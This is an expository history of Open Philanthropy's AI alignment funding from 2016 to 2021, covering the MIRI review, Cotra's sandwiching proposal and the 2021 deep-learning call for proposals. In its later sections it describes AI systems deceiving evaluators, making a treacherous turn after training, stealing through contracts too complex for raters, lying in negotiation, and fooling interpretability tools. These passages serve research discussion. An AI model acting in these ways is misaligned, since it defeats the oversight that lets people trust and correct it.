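# Open Philanthropy's 2021 turn to funding empirical alignment research on deep learning

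## What Open Philanthropy funded before 2021, and its doubts about MIRI's theory

Open Philanthropy, an American foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence since 2015. In October 2021 it invited proposals for AI alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. The call looks like a turn from mathematical theory, of the kind that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had pursued, to experiments on trained networks. Whether it was one depends on what the foundation had funded before then and what it thought of the theory while funding it.

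AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. Deep learning is the method behind most of today's AI. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters over many examples until the network produces the right outputs. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand or can simply read it. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text. Developers often train such models further on human feedback. People rate or compare the outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

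According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 account, MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent several years mainly on writing and conferences. In 2013 it changed its name and moved to technical research. Its main programme, agent foundations, is a mathematical study of how an ideally reliable reasoning agent would work, largely independent of how engineers currently build AI.

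### The 2016 review

The foundation found this work hard to judge because MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and few people had the background to assess it. Before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy set up an elaborate review. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it considered noteworthy. The foundation had asked it to favour work by newer staff, since the practical question was what one more hire would contribute. Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the external reviewers. The fifth result was confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, for review. Dewey also spent about 100 hours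 trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety, which included many conversations with MIRI's staff. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

The four advisors were pursuing research directions of their own. MIRI (2016) pointed out that all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which framed safety as a set of problems within machine learning.

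Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. One outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), explained the idea with the digits of π. Nobody knows the 10^100th digit, but it follows from the definition of π, so classical probability theory gives the statement "it is 7" a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A reasoner with limited computing time should instead assign it about 1/10, and its probabilities for the ten possible digits should sum to 1. Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors proposed a scheme for this in *Inductive Coherence*. A program M takes a number n and a formula f. As n grows, its output M(n, f) converges to a probability for f, respecting certain logical relations between formulas along the way. A companion paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*,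 dealt with learning from observed regularities. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should consider a late digit as likely to be 5 as 3, even without a proof.

The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about self-reference. They considered software that installs a new version of itself only after proving the new version sound. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot fully verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar instead built a hierarchy in which a system that can survive n rounds of such checking approves a successor that can survive n−1. Each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. They implemented this in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proof.

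This last paper impressed its outside reviewer, who guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The advisors' doubts were about its usefulness. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of and still felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected future AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps, rather than theorem provers. Another thought developers would probably have to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". This was an early version of the case for experiments, made five years before the call. The same advisor, though, rated the paper about as promising as other safety research and thought the case for its relevance was stronger than usual if one granted its assumptions.

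*Inductive Coherence* received worse reviews. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection noted that its algorithm takes time doubly exponential in n, and suspected that no one could tell how far M(n, f) for a small n lies from its eventual value, so it would be of little use to someone who has to act soon. One of the two advisors who read the paper complained more broadly that a guarantee about what a system will eventually conclude is little help in understanding a system that thinks for a while and then acts. This advisor wanted research on actual systems, such as double Q-learning, which corrects a standard learning algorithm's systematic overestimates of how well things will go.

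Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, answered point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). On the running time, he replied that existing theories of ideal induction are uncomputable, so a doubly exponential algorithm is progress. He had nothing against double Q-learning, but expected machine learning researchers to do that sort of work without MIRI's help. He saw two underlying disagreements. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of transformative AI comes first. "Transformative AI" is the foundation's term for AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The second disagreement matters a great deal, because if deep learning produces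 transformative AI first whatever MIRI does, a theory of some better-understood kind of machine has far fewer ways to help.

Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisors that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems of agent foundations would be crucial, although some thought solutions would be valuable but hard to reach. Internal and external reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. The foundation compared all the work reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisors added that a supervised student would have done substantially more. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress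 and that the agenda had limited potential compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second conclusion particularly tentative.

MIRI had predicted a cool reception. Before the reviews, Soares sent the foundation his odds that outside reviewers would call each paper "good": 20% for *Inductive Coherence*, 8% for its companion, 25% for an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and 10% for the HOL paper. He expected the internal reviewers to be less impressed by what the work meant for AI risk than by the progress it made on MIRI's own terms. MIRI thought that readers who had not discussed the work at length would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was good. If so, the reviews are weak evidence against the work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem but saw no compelling alternative. The HOL paper got the warmest response, although Soares had given it half the odds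 of *Inductive Coherence*. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the companion paper's result incorrect, but one reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and suspected they could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

MIRI publicly described the reviews as "generally negative" and said the criticisms were reasonable, or at least needed a longer conversation. Its main reply was that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to a more significant result, logical induction. Logical induction was the fifth result in the review and the only one that no outside reviewer had seen.

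### Why MIRI got $500,000, and then much more

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations. Several of its reasons for giving money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else was working on it, and had inspired or helped other researchers. Its staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review. Other reasons came from uncertainty. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most favourable of the advisors, and a line of research that conventional funders would not support might be worth sustaining. The foundation thought one could argue for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose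 the one that best signalled its attitude.

Open Philanthropy also had the intuition that safety research works best when "closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning research", and MIRI's staff, with one recent exception, had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. In two years' time, the foundation expected to want a clearer case for MIRI's theory, good results from the second, machine-learning agenda that MIRI had announced in May 2016, or some other new benefit.

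In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one machine learning researcher, well regarded in the field and interested in AI safety, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims in a way that both respects logic and learns from patterns, which combines the aims of the two earlier papers. On balance, the advisors' opinions still left the foundation sceptical of MIRI's research, but it wrote that there was now a more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget and still less than the yearly sum the foundation had refused in 2016.

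Open Philanthropy used a different procedure to set the next two amounts, $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 (including a top-up that November) and $7,703,750 in 2020. Both times, it said its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as before, and the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors, set the figure. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read and discussed what the grantees submitted, then each voted on how to split a fixed budget among several organisations, and the foundation averaged the votes. It adopted this method because it found grant sizes hard to judge, and it warned other donors that its investigations of these organisations were sometimes shallower than people assumed.

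So the largest grant MIRI had ever received is poor evidence that the foundation had been persuaded of the value of agent foundations. A vote on general support reflects confidence in the organisation as well as in the mathematics, and the foundation reported no new technical review. But the grant is evidence that the foundation's doubts in 2016 did not lead it to withdraw its support steadily. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the second half of the 2019 award together came to $4.38 million a year over two years, roughly 60% of the budget it expected for 2020 and 2021.

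Good Ventures, the foundation that has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, recorded a smaller figure for the same grant, $6,243,750, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). The $1,460,000 difference matches the $1.46 million that MIRI attributed to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had partnered with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with that partnership, but other funders supplied the money, so MIRI still received the full $7,703,750.

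The four general-support grants total $14,606,250. A separate $150,000 grant paid for a project to help programmers move into AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*.

### The money that went to machine learning

Open Philanthropy made its first substantial AI grant in 2015, adding $1,186,000 to a call for proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose programme Elon Musk had funded with $10 million. The 37 winning projects ranged from preference learning to weapons policy, and one was Fallenstein's at MIRI. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff regretted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented and suspected that the modest budgets had put off some strong applicants from leading institutions.

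The next year, Open Philanthropy made a bigger grant to a university. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre, known as CHAI, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That is about $1.1 million a year, while MIRI got $500,000 around the same time. The grant was meant to establish AI safety as an academic field. CHAI planned to study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave, but also conceptual questions about ideal value systems, so this grant did not pay purely for experimental work either.

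In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) made a much larger grant, committing $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that mostly worked on advancing AI itself. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and took on joint oversight of its safety and governance work. The foundation expected more benefit from the influence this gave it than from supporting any particular line of research. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, two of the four advisors who had assessed MIRI, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

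Smaller grants increased the supply of researchers. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning supported seven people in its 2018 class with $1,245,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018) and eight in its 2019 class with $2,325,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019). In 2020, Open Philanthropy chose ten fellows from more than 380 applicants and gave them $2,300,000. Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, received $1,111,000 in December 2019 for students working on robustness and value learning (Longterm Wiki, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*). Open Philanthropy gave CHAI another $200,000 for students and postdocs. It also gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that assists university groups, $403,890 for its work with CHAI (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential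 Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, 2017) and a further $705,000, partly to employ machine learning researchers.

| Recipient | Awards made | Total |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, general support | 2016–2020 | $14,606,250 |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 |
| CHAI, including grants through BERI | 2016–2019 | $6,864,440 |
| Doctoral fellowships | 2018–2020 | $5,870,000 |
| Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | 2019 | $1,111,000 |

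MIRI accounts for a quarter of the money in the table, or just over half without the OpenAI grant, which arguably bought a board seat more than it bought research. The higher figure is the most favourable to the idea that the funding was mainly theoretical, but it overstates theory's share. It leaves out a January 2019 grant to BERI and counts all of MIRI's money as agent foundations, although MIRI also spent general support on fellowships, workshops and internships.

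CHAI received a five-year renewal in January 2021, nine months before the call for proposals. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the amount as $11,955,246, a figure updated in 2024. Like most of the earlier grants, the renewal funded people and an institution and let them choose their own problems.

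## The argument of March 2021 for experiments on large models, and MIRI's answer

Two months after the CHAI renewal, Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, published an essay called *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She proposed that alignment researchers take large models that already know more than some people about a subject and work out how those people could get the best out of them. Cotra was writing for herself, and said that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise this work and was not taking applications for it. A reader asked why, since several people worried about the long-term problem were already doing such research. She answered that the foundation did not yet know how promoting it compared with other uses of its time and money.

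Her main example was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But its training had only rewarded it for predicting text. Given a question that reads like a forum post, it tends to reply as a forum user would, even if it has learned enough to give a better answer. Doctors could grade the answers, but only until a model knows more than any available grader. So Cotra asked how graders who know less than the model could train it to give the best advice it can, and how anyone would know that they had succeeded.

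She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it was better, or potentially better, at some task than a large group of people, such as the workers on the piecework site Mechanical Turk. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but it was a poor test case for her purposes because winning or losing provides a perfect training signal. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, for which nobody can write down a formula for success. She wanted researchers to start from an existing model, preferably with well over a billion parameters, and did not count making the model bigger as part of this work.

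The closest thing to an example was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by a team that Christiano led at OpenAI. The team trained a language model on people's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, and it learned to write better summaries than the posters had. Optimising too hard for the predicted ratings made the summaries repetitive and offensive, so the team added a penalty for straying too far from the human examples. The raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one, but Cotra wanted experiments in which raters would need help to do so.

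### Sandwiching

Cotra suggested a method called sandwiching, which tests whether people who know less than a model about a task can, with help, train it as well as experts could. The model is more capable at the task than the first group but less capable than the experts.

One of her examples was writing short functions that solve simple programming puzzles. Expert software engineers first write solutions and rate the model's attempts, and the researchers train the model on both. The result shows what the model can do under good supervision. The researchers then try to match that performance with supervision only from people who cannot program. These novices cannot judge a function by reading it, so the researchers have to help them. They might train another model to explain technical terms, get the coding model to justify its choices in plain language, or split a puzzle into pieces small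 enough for a novice to check. They might also train the novices and filter out their less reliable ratings. If the novices' model writes code as well as the engineers' model, the help has made up for the missing expertise.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that this only works if no data from the experts gets into the second round of training, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed this more. He doubted that anyone would manage it without new theoretical ideas, and expected the most impressive-looking results to come from models that merely looked good to their raters. Cotra replied that few people had tried and that nobody knew how hard the problem was. Wentworth thought similar problems provided plenty of evidence of its difficulty. For example, business owners who know no law have for centuries had to trust lawyers to draft their contracts, and they usually end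 up with worse ones than owners with legal expertise would.

Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model. For models that surpass everyone, Cotra suggested using hindsight instead. Researchers could train one stock-picking model on people's judgements and another on how prices moved over the following year, then compare the two. She expected that techniques that had worked across many tasks and levels of human ability would probably keep working as models surpassed the best humans.

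### What a funder would gain

Cotra compared her proposal with three existing kinds of alignment research and supported all of them. Experiments with simple games and other small artificial settings can demonstrate a problem cleanly, but she thought solutions found on large models were more likely to carry over to still more capable ones. Mainstream machine-learning safety research already used fairly large networks. It included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions). But it seldom dealt with models that had more knowledge than their supervisors, and researchers did it for so many reasons that a newcomer worried about catastrophe could struggle to find relevant problems or a suitable mentor.

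The remaining kind was conceptual research, done with pen and paper, and Cotra's main examples were MIRI and Christiano. Her reasons for preferring work on large models were largely practical. Funders and other researchers would find it easier to tell whether a paper on large models had made progress, which mattered to Open Philanthropy because it had found MIRI's work so hard to assess in 2016. More people could also do the work, since much of it was software engineering, managing contractors and common sense, while conceptual research seemed to require a rare and hard-to-define taste. Cotra guessed that a strong generalist with a background in software could retrain in six to twelve months and contribute under a lead researcher. She thought the work could in the long run absorb a steady share of all machine learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%, but at the time only a few organisations offered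 jobs in it. The results would also be more likely to persuade machine learning researchers who had no particular interest in long-term risk. Cotra considered this an advantage but would not have supported the work for that reason alone.

Cotra also needed to explain what experiments could teach, because a field can be easy to judge and easy to join and still miss the hardest part of its problem. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2021) asked her what experiments would reveal that theory could not. She answered that the first reasonable method anyone thinks of might work, provided that someone has sorted out how to train the human judges, how much data to collect, and how to break up the questions. In that case, the theory is easy and researchers lack only practice. If alignment instead needs a major theoretical insight, laboratories will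 still need practical experience to apply it. In the essay, she added that it would be better to encounter serious problems first in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, while researchers have time to study them.

### The 2020 forecast

Cotra had another reason to concentrate on large neural networks. In 2020 she had circulated a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which estimated when someone could afford to train a single model with transformative effects. She estimated that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, and guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would have to be about ten times larger. She then used trends in machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train it. Her central estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, and the full range covered some 22 orders of magnitude. She combined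 this with projections of hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and willingness to spend, and got a median of 2053, which she rounded to 2050. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Open Philanthropy cared less about the median estimate than about the chance of an early arrival. Cotra told Filan that the foundation mainly wanted to know whether there was a good case that transformative AI could plausibly come within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the foundation could guess which institutions would build it and what kind of network they would use, and choose research to match. The people to talk to would be machine learning researchers and doctoral students. If transformative AI were certain to be more than 30 years away, she would have put more into slow investments such as work with high-school students.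 She estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%.

This forecast probably strengthened a bet that Open Philanthropy had already made. Cotra's account gives only modest support to the inference that it led the foundation to fund experiments on large networks. She said that the foundation had been betting on the 10-to-20-year possibility before she wrote the report. Her research ideas did not come from the report's probabilities either, although writing it had taught her a lot about machine learning and introduced her to people in the field.

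In 2022, too late to affect the call for proposals, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and her probability by 2036 to 35%. She had come to think that models able to automate most AI research would be enough to set off the transformation, and that such models would be easier to train. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her original report was nearly right about spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, whereas the true figure was 200%. She had told Filan that she knew less about algorithmic progress than about hardware prices or spending.

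Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has since argued that beliefs like the 2050 median controlled Open Philanthropy's funding and were plainly wrong at the time. A commenter on his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) replied that many of the foundation's staff had expected AI sooner, and that most of its AI safety money seemed to have gone to work aimed at scenarios with timelines under 30 years and a higher risk of disaster. The comment gave no breakdown of the grants, but it agrees with what Cotra had said in 2021.

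### Three objections

In her essay, Cotra replied to the objections she expected. The most serious was that her projects might do nothing about a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during training and testing but pursues other goals afterwards. Favourable ratings cannot distinguish such a system from an honest one. She conceded that she had not designed the projects to detect or correct this. But she thought that most other research did not address it either, apart from some conceptual work that might not succeed, and that more ordinary failures made up a significant part of the total risk. She also expected weaker models to show milder forms of treachery first, which experimenters could learn to provoke and study. That helps only if experimenters can recognise the milder forms. If they look only at a model's outputs, they may train away the deceptions they notice and leave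 the rest.

Another objection was that companies would do the work anyway, because everyone wants useful AI. Cotra replied that a company would choose tasks with easy feedback, hire the best raters it could find and often just train a bigger model, whereas sandwiching deliberately does without the best raters. She guessed that all projects based on human demonstrations and feedback cost at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, against tens of millions for other alignment research, and that without Christiano a summarisation paper of similar quality might have taken another year or so. These are good reasons to fund sandwiching but weaker ones to fund ordinary human feedback, which Cotra also wanted to continue, because a donor may only be speeding up work that companies would soon have paid for.

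The work might also speed up AI by showing investors what the models could do. Cotra estimated that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about 100 times as much as on the kind of alignment research she was proposing. If the figures were $30 billion and $300 million, an extra $3 million would increase the alignment work by 1%, but it would have to attract another $300 million of investment to increase AI spending by 1%. She thought each dollar was unlikely to attract 100 more when investors were already enthusiastic, and she was not convinced that faster progress would be harmful overall. However, the calculation is about an average dollar, and one striking demonstration could attract far more money than it cost. Cotra accepted that demonstrations were much more likely than written arguments to attract investment. This risk reduced her enthusiasm somewhat, largely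 out of deference to people who worried about it more.

### Yudkowsky and Hubinger on the draft

At the beginning of March, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Evan Hubinger commented on a draft of the essay, in which Cotra had written that most MIRI researchers probably considered such work very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky thought this was unfair. He said that every year or two he asked Chris Olah whether he had all the resources he could use, or reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on Olah's research. Olah, one of the foundation's advisors in the 2016 review, works on reverse engineering neural networks. Cotra changed the passage to say that Yudkowsky felt "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of other alignment work outside MIRI, and Yudkowsky endorsed the new wording. He added that if Open Philanthropy passed up a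 proposal as good as the summarisation paper, he would start writing to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Cotra about which experiments to do. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. Training on ratings shapes a model's behavior from outside but leaves the model a black box. Yudkowsky had more hope for methods that would find the knowledge inside the model and use it, and he believed that if AI was still this opaque when it surpassed human abilities, everyone would die. Hubinger called research on the transparency of language models the most valuable direction within standard machine learning. Both men therefore recommended empirical work on trained networks, and neither proposed agent foundations instead.

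Cotra liked the idea of transparency but doubted that the existing tools, which reminded her of neuroscience, would scale to models whose concepts people do not share. She also worried that selecting models for how good they looked under those tools might produce models that merely looked good. Hubinger considered that risk manageable. He thought that if a model was actively trying to fool the tools, its developers had already lost. The tools would be useful earlier, for seeing what was happening during training and keeping it from producing such a model. His answer to the treacherous turn was more direct than Cotra's, although in 2021 it was still a hope.

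Yudkowsky saw sandwiching as a separate and in some ways more ambitious project than getting GPT-3 to reveal what it knew. He particularly distrusted the assumption that a method that worked in a sandwiching experiment would keep working afterwards. It might have worked only because the model was too weak to model human psychology in detail, because the experimenters applied little optimisation pressure, or because they tested the model in the same setting in which they had trained it. A more powerful system could break all of these conditions at once. He did not think the experiments were useless, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions on which their success might depend.

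Hubinger worried that people would spend their time on product engineering and learn little about alignment. He suggested asking them to make GPT-3 answer questions honestly. Cotra thought this would lead to work on lies that anyone could spot, and would exclude projects such as the coding one. Hubinger accepted the first point and came to view her proposal more favourably, though he still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

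Yudkowsky also had more faith in a call for proposals that described a key problem precisely and let applicants choose how to attack it, because in his experience 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well. Cotra basically agreed, and revised the essay to present her recipe for projects as only one possibility.

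## The October 2021 call for proposals and its reception

On 28 October 2021 Open Philanthropy published its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment that work with deep learning systems*, which was roughly the kind of call that Yudkowsky preferred. In it Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the programme, described several ways that training advanced AI could go wrong. They named four research directions and let applicants choose their own projects. Anyone could apply, whether from a university, from a company or independently, for up to $1 million over at most two years.

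Bergal and Beckstead had already asked for comments on a draft in August, in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP* (2021), on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. They were unlikely to add or remove research directions but were willing to change almost anything else. The draft had a limit of $750,000 and a deadline of 1 December, and its passage on truthful AI still contained a reminder to think of more reasons for the work. Open Philanthropy then raised the limit, halved the maximum length of a project description to five pages, and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022, which it later extended by a week.

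Unlike most of the earlier grants, the new ones would pay for individual projects. Open Philanthropy would not renew them, though it might invite the best grantees to apply for larger ones. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months. Applicants also had to explain how a good result would help prevent the failures that Beckstead and Bergal described, and the foundation promised to examine these explanations critically. This requirement offered some protection against the product engineering that Hubinger had feared. The foundation was also willing to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, which outsiders could now train further for a fee.

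### The stated reasons, and four ways for human feedback to fail

Beckstead and Bergal signed the explanation of the foundation's reasons and warned that it might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole. They thought it plausible that later this century AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. Such systems might acquire objectives that nobody wanted and seek power to achieve them, until people lost most or all influence over the future. It might also be hard to build a powerful system and be highly certain that its objectives were good. If less trustworthy systems were cheaper or quicker to build, companies and armed forces would have a reason to use them anyway. Beckstead and Bergal therefore wanted research that would make trustworthy systems easier to build.

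Beckstead and Bergal cited Cotra's forecast, but their own claim, "plausible later this century", is much weaker than her median of 2050, and their argument does not require transformative AI to arrive within 10 or 20 years. It assumes that advanced AI will consist of large neural networks, and they limited the call to that case.

Beckstead and Bergal listed four ways that training a large network on human feedback could fail. The first was inadequate feedback, where people cannot rate a behaviour properly because it is too complex or its consequences appear too slowly. Cotra's part of the call gave the example of a model that raters penalise for blatant theft. The model may learn to enter financial contracts that amount to theft but are too complicated for the raters to recognise as such.

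The second case is deceiving human evaluators. The system has picked up unwanted objectives and understands its evaluators well. It deliberately does things that look good to them but have bad consequences.

Competent misgeneralization can happen even when the ratings are excellent. The system behaves well during training, but in a new situation it keeps its abilities and pursues an objective its designers did not want. Suppose a robot learns to fetch a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a course. If someone moves the coin, the robot may still run skilfully to the right-hand end and ignore the coin. The last failure, deceptive misgeneralization, is also called the treacherous turn.

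The August draft showed more clearly how the four problems fit together. It had two main failures, inadequate feedback and competent misgeneralization, and a deceptive version of each. Feedback is inadequate when the ratings are wrong, while in competent misgeneralization the ratings are right but the system has learned something else that happens to fit them. Both problems are worse if the system is working against its designers. Unlike Cotra's March proposal, the call listed the treacherous turn among the problems to solve, so at least one of the four research directions had to offer a way to catch a system whose raters find nothing to object to.

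### Measuring risks that grow with capability

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisors in the 2016 review, wrote the direction on measuring and forecasting risks. He defined a measurement as a reproducible quantity, or set of quantities, associated with some phenomenon. This excluded single anecdotes, thought experiments, theorems and new methods for improving a model's performance. He thought that researchers had not yet found ways to measure many of the most important risks, and that doing so would be real progress. The definition applied only to his direction, and since it excluded performance methods as well as theorems, it was hardly a judgement on theory.

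Steinhardt was most interested in failures that get worse as models become more capable. One project he suggested was to train a model on ratings from rushed crowd workers and have a more careful supervisor look for the bad outputs the workers had let through. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with stronger models to learn whether a slightly more attentive supervisor can steer a much more powerful model, or whether supervision has to improve about as fast as the models do. Steinhardt would still consider a study of deception valuable if it found none, provided the attempt was a good one.

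He also wanted to know which abilities appear suddenly. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, quadrupling a model's size could raise a standard translation score from 5 to 25, while a 1,750-fold increase raised accuracy on questions about everyday physics only from 65% to 85%. A developer who had seen only the smaller models would have had trouble predicting either result.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed the call on the day it came out in *Alignment Newsletter #168* (2021). He liked all four directions. He thought that if a measurement correlated strongly with the risk of catastrophe, choosing the AI system with the lowest score would reduce that risk. But a low score would not give him high confidence that the system was safe, because a system waiting for its chance to make a treacherous turn would get a low score too. He also thought measurements might reveal facts that researchers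 could use to build better theories, and those theories might then justify high confidence. Measurements would also provide evidence for people who are not persuaded by conceptual arguments.

### Supervising a model that knows more than its raters

In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra turned the sandwiching proposal from her March essay into a research direction for applicants. She first considered the alternative to human feedback, which is to train a model to maximise something simple, such as quarterly profits. A sufficiently intelligent model might discover that the easiest way to do this is to steal, manipulate whoever keeps the accounts, or capture the regulator. Human raters can discourage obvious misconduct, but they would miss it in complicated contracts. If they instead penalise everything they do not understand, the model becomes less useful and may lose its market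 to competitors who train on profits. Cotra therefore asked for ways to give good feedback on subjects that the model understands better than its raters.

In one of her examples, English-speaking raters have to reward a model for translating accurately, even though they do not know the other language. In another, a model plays a negotiation game for money and is rewarded for both its winnings and the raters' approval. Lying wins money and the raters cannot reliably detect it, so the experiment would show how the model behaves when the two rewards conflict.

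Besides techniques from her essay, Cotra listed a newer one that varied how long people thought before rating a model's outputs. Researchers would train the model first on ratings made after one minute of thought, then ten minutes, then an hour. They would then check whether it also did well by the standard of people who had thought for five hours. If it did, that would be some evidence that a model can learn to meet a higher standard than any its raters had applied. Cotra was especially interested in studies of how performance changes with the amount of human labour. Developers could use such studies to judge whether a technique was worth the labour it required.

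Shah summarised this direction in his newsletter without giving an opinion of it.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

A model's own account of what it is doing could also help its raters, if they could trust it. Owain Evans, who wrote the direction on truthful and honest AI, called a system truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round to do better in science quizzes. A truthful system need not know much, since it can give vague answers or refuse to answer.

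Evans suggested asking an honest system what it expects its actions to lead to and using the answer as part of the training reward. More speculatively, people could ask the system how it would behave in situations it has not yet encountered, which might expose a misgeneralization before it did harm. Both ideas depend on the system having beliefs it can report. Evans admitted that it was unclear what it would mean for GPT-3 to believe something. If GPT-3 can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no", it is hard to say whether GPT-3 itself knows that the answer is "yes".

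One project he described was an experiment that Christiano had proposed. Researchers train a model to translate German, Spanish and French into English. They then train it to answer questions about the German and Spanish honestly, and test whether its answers about the French are honest too. They may train its answers about the French to sound plausible and coherent, but not to be accurate. French stands for the subjects on which people will one day be unable to check an AI system's answers. The researchers can in fact check the answers about the French, which makes the experiment informative but also means that it only simulates the case that matters.

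Shah was less interested in truthfulness itself than in the methods that would produce it. Most of the techniques Evans mentioned, such as human feedback and training on carefully chosen texts, would also work for alignment in general. Shah therefore expected truthfulness to help alignment mainly as a good test case, because a method for making a model truthful could probably be used to impose other constraints. He accepted that truthful systems would also benefit society directly.

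### Reverse engineering a network

Evans's questions about belief, like the problem of the treacherous turn, lead to the study of a network's internals, which was Olah's subject. In *Interpretability*, Olah (2021) called for work on mechanistic interpretability, his term for reverse engineering a trained network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand. Yudkowsky and Hubinger had recommended similar work in March.

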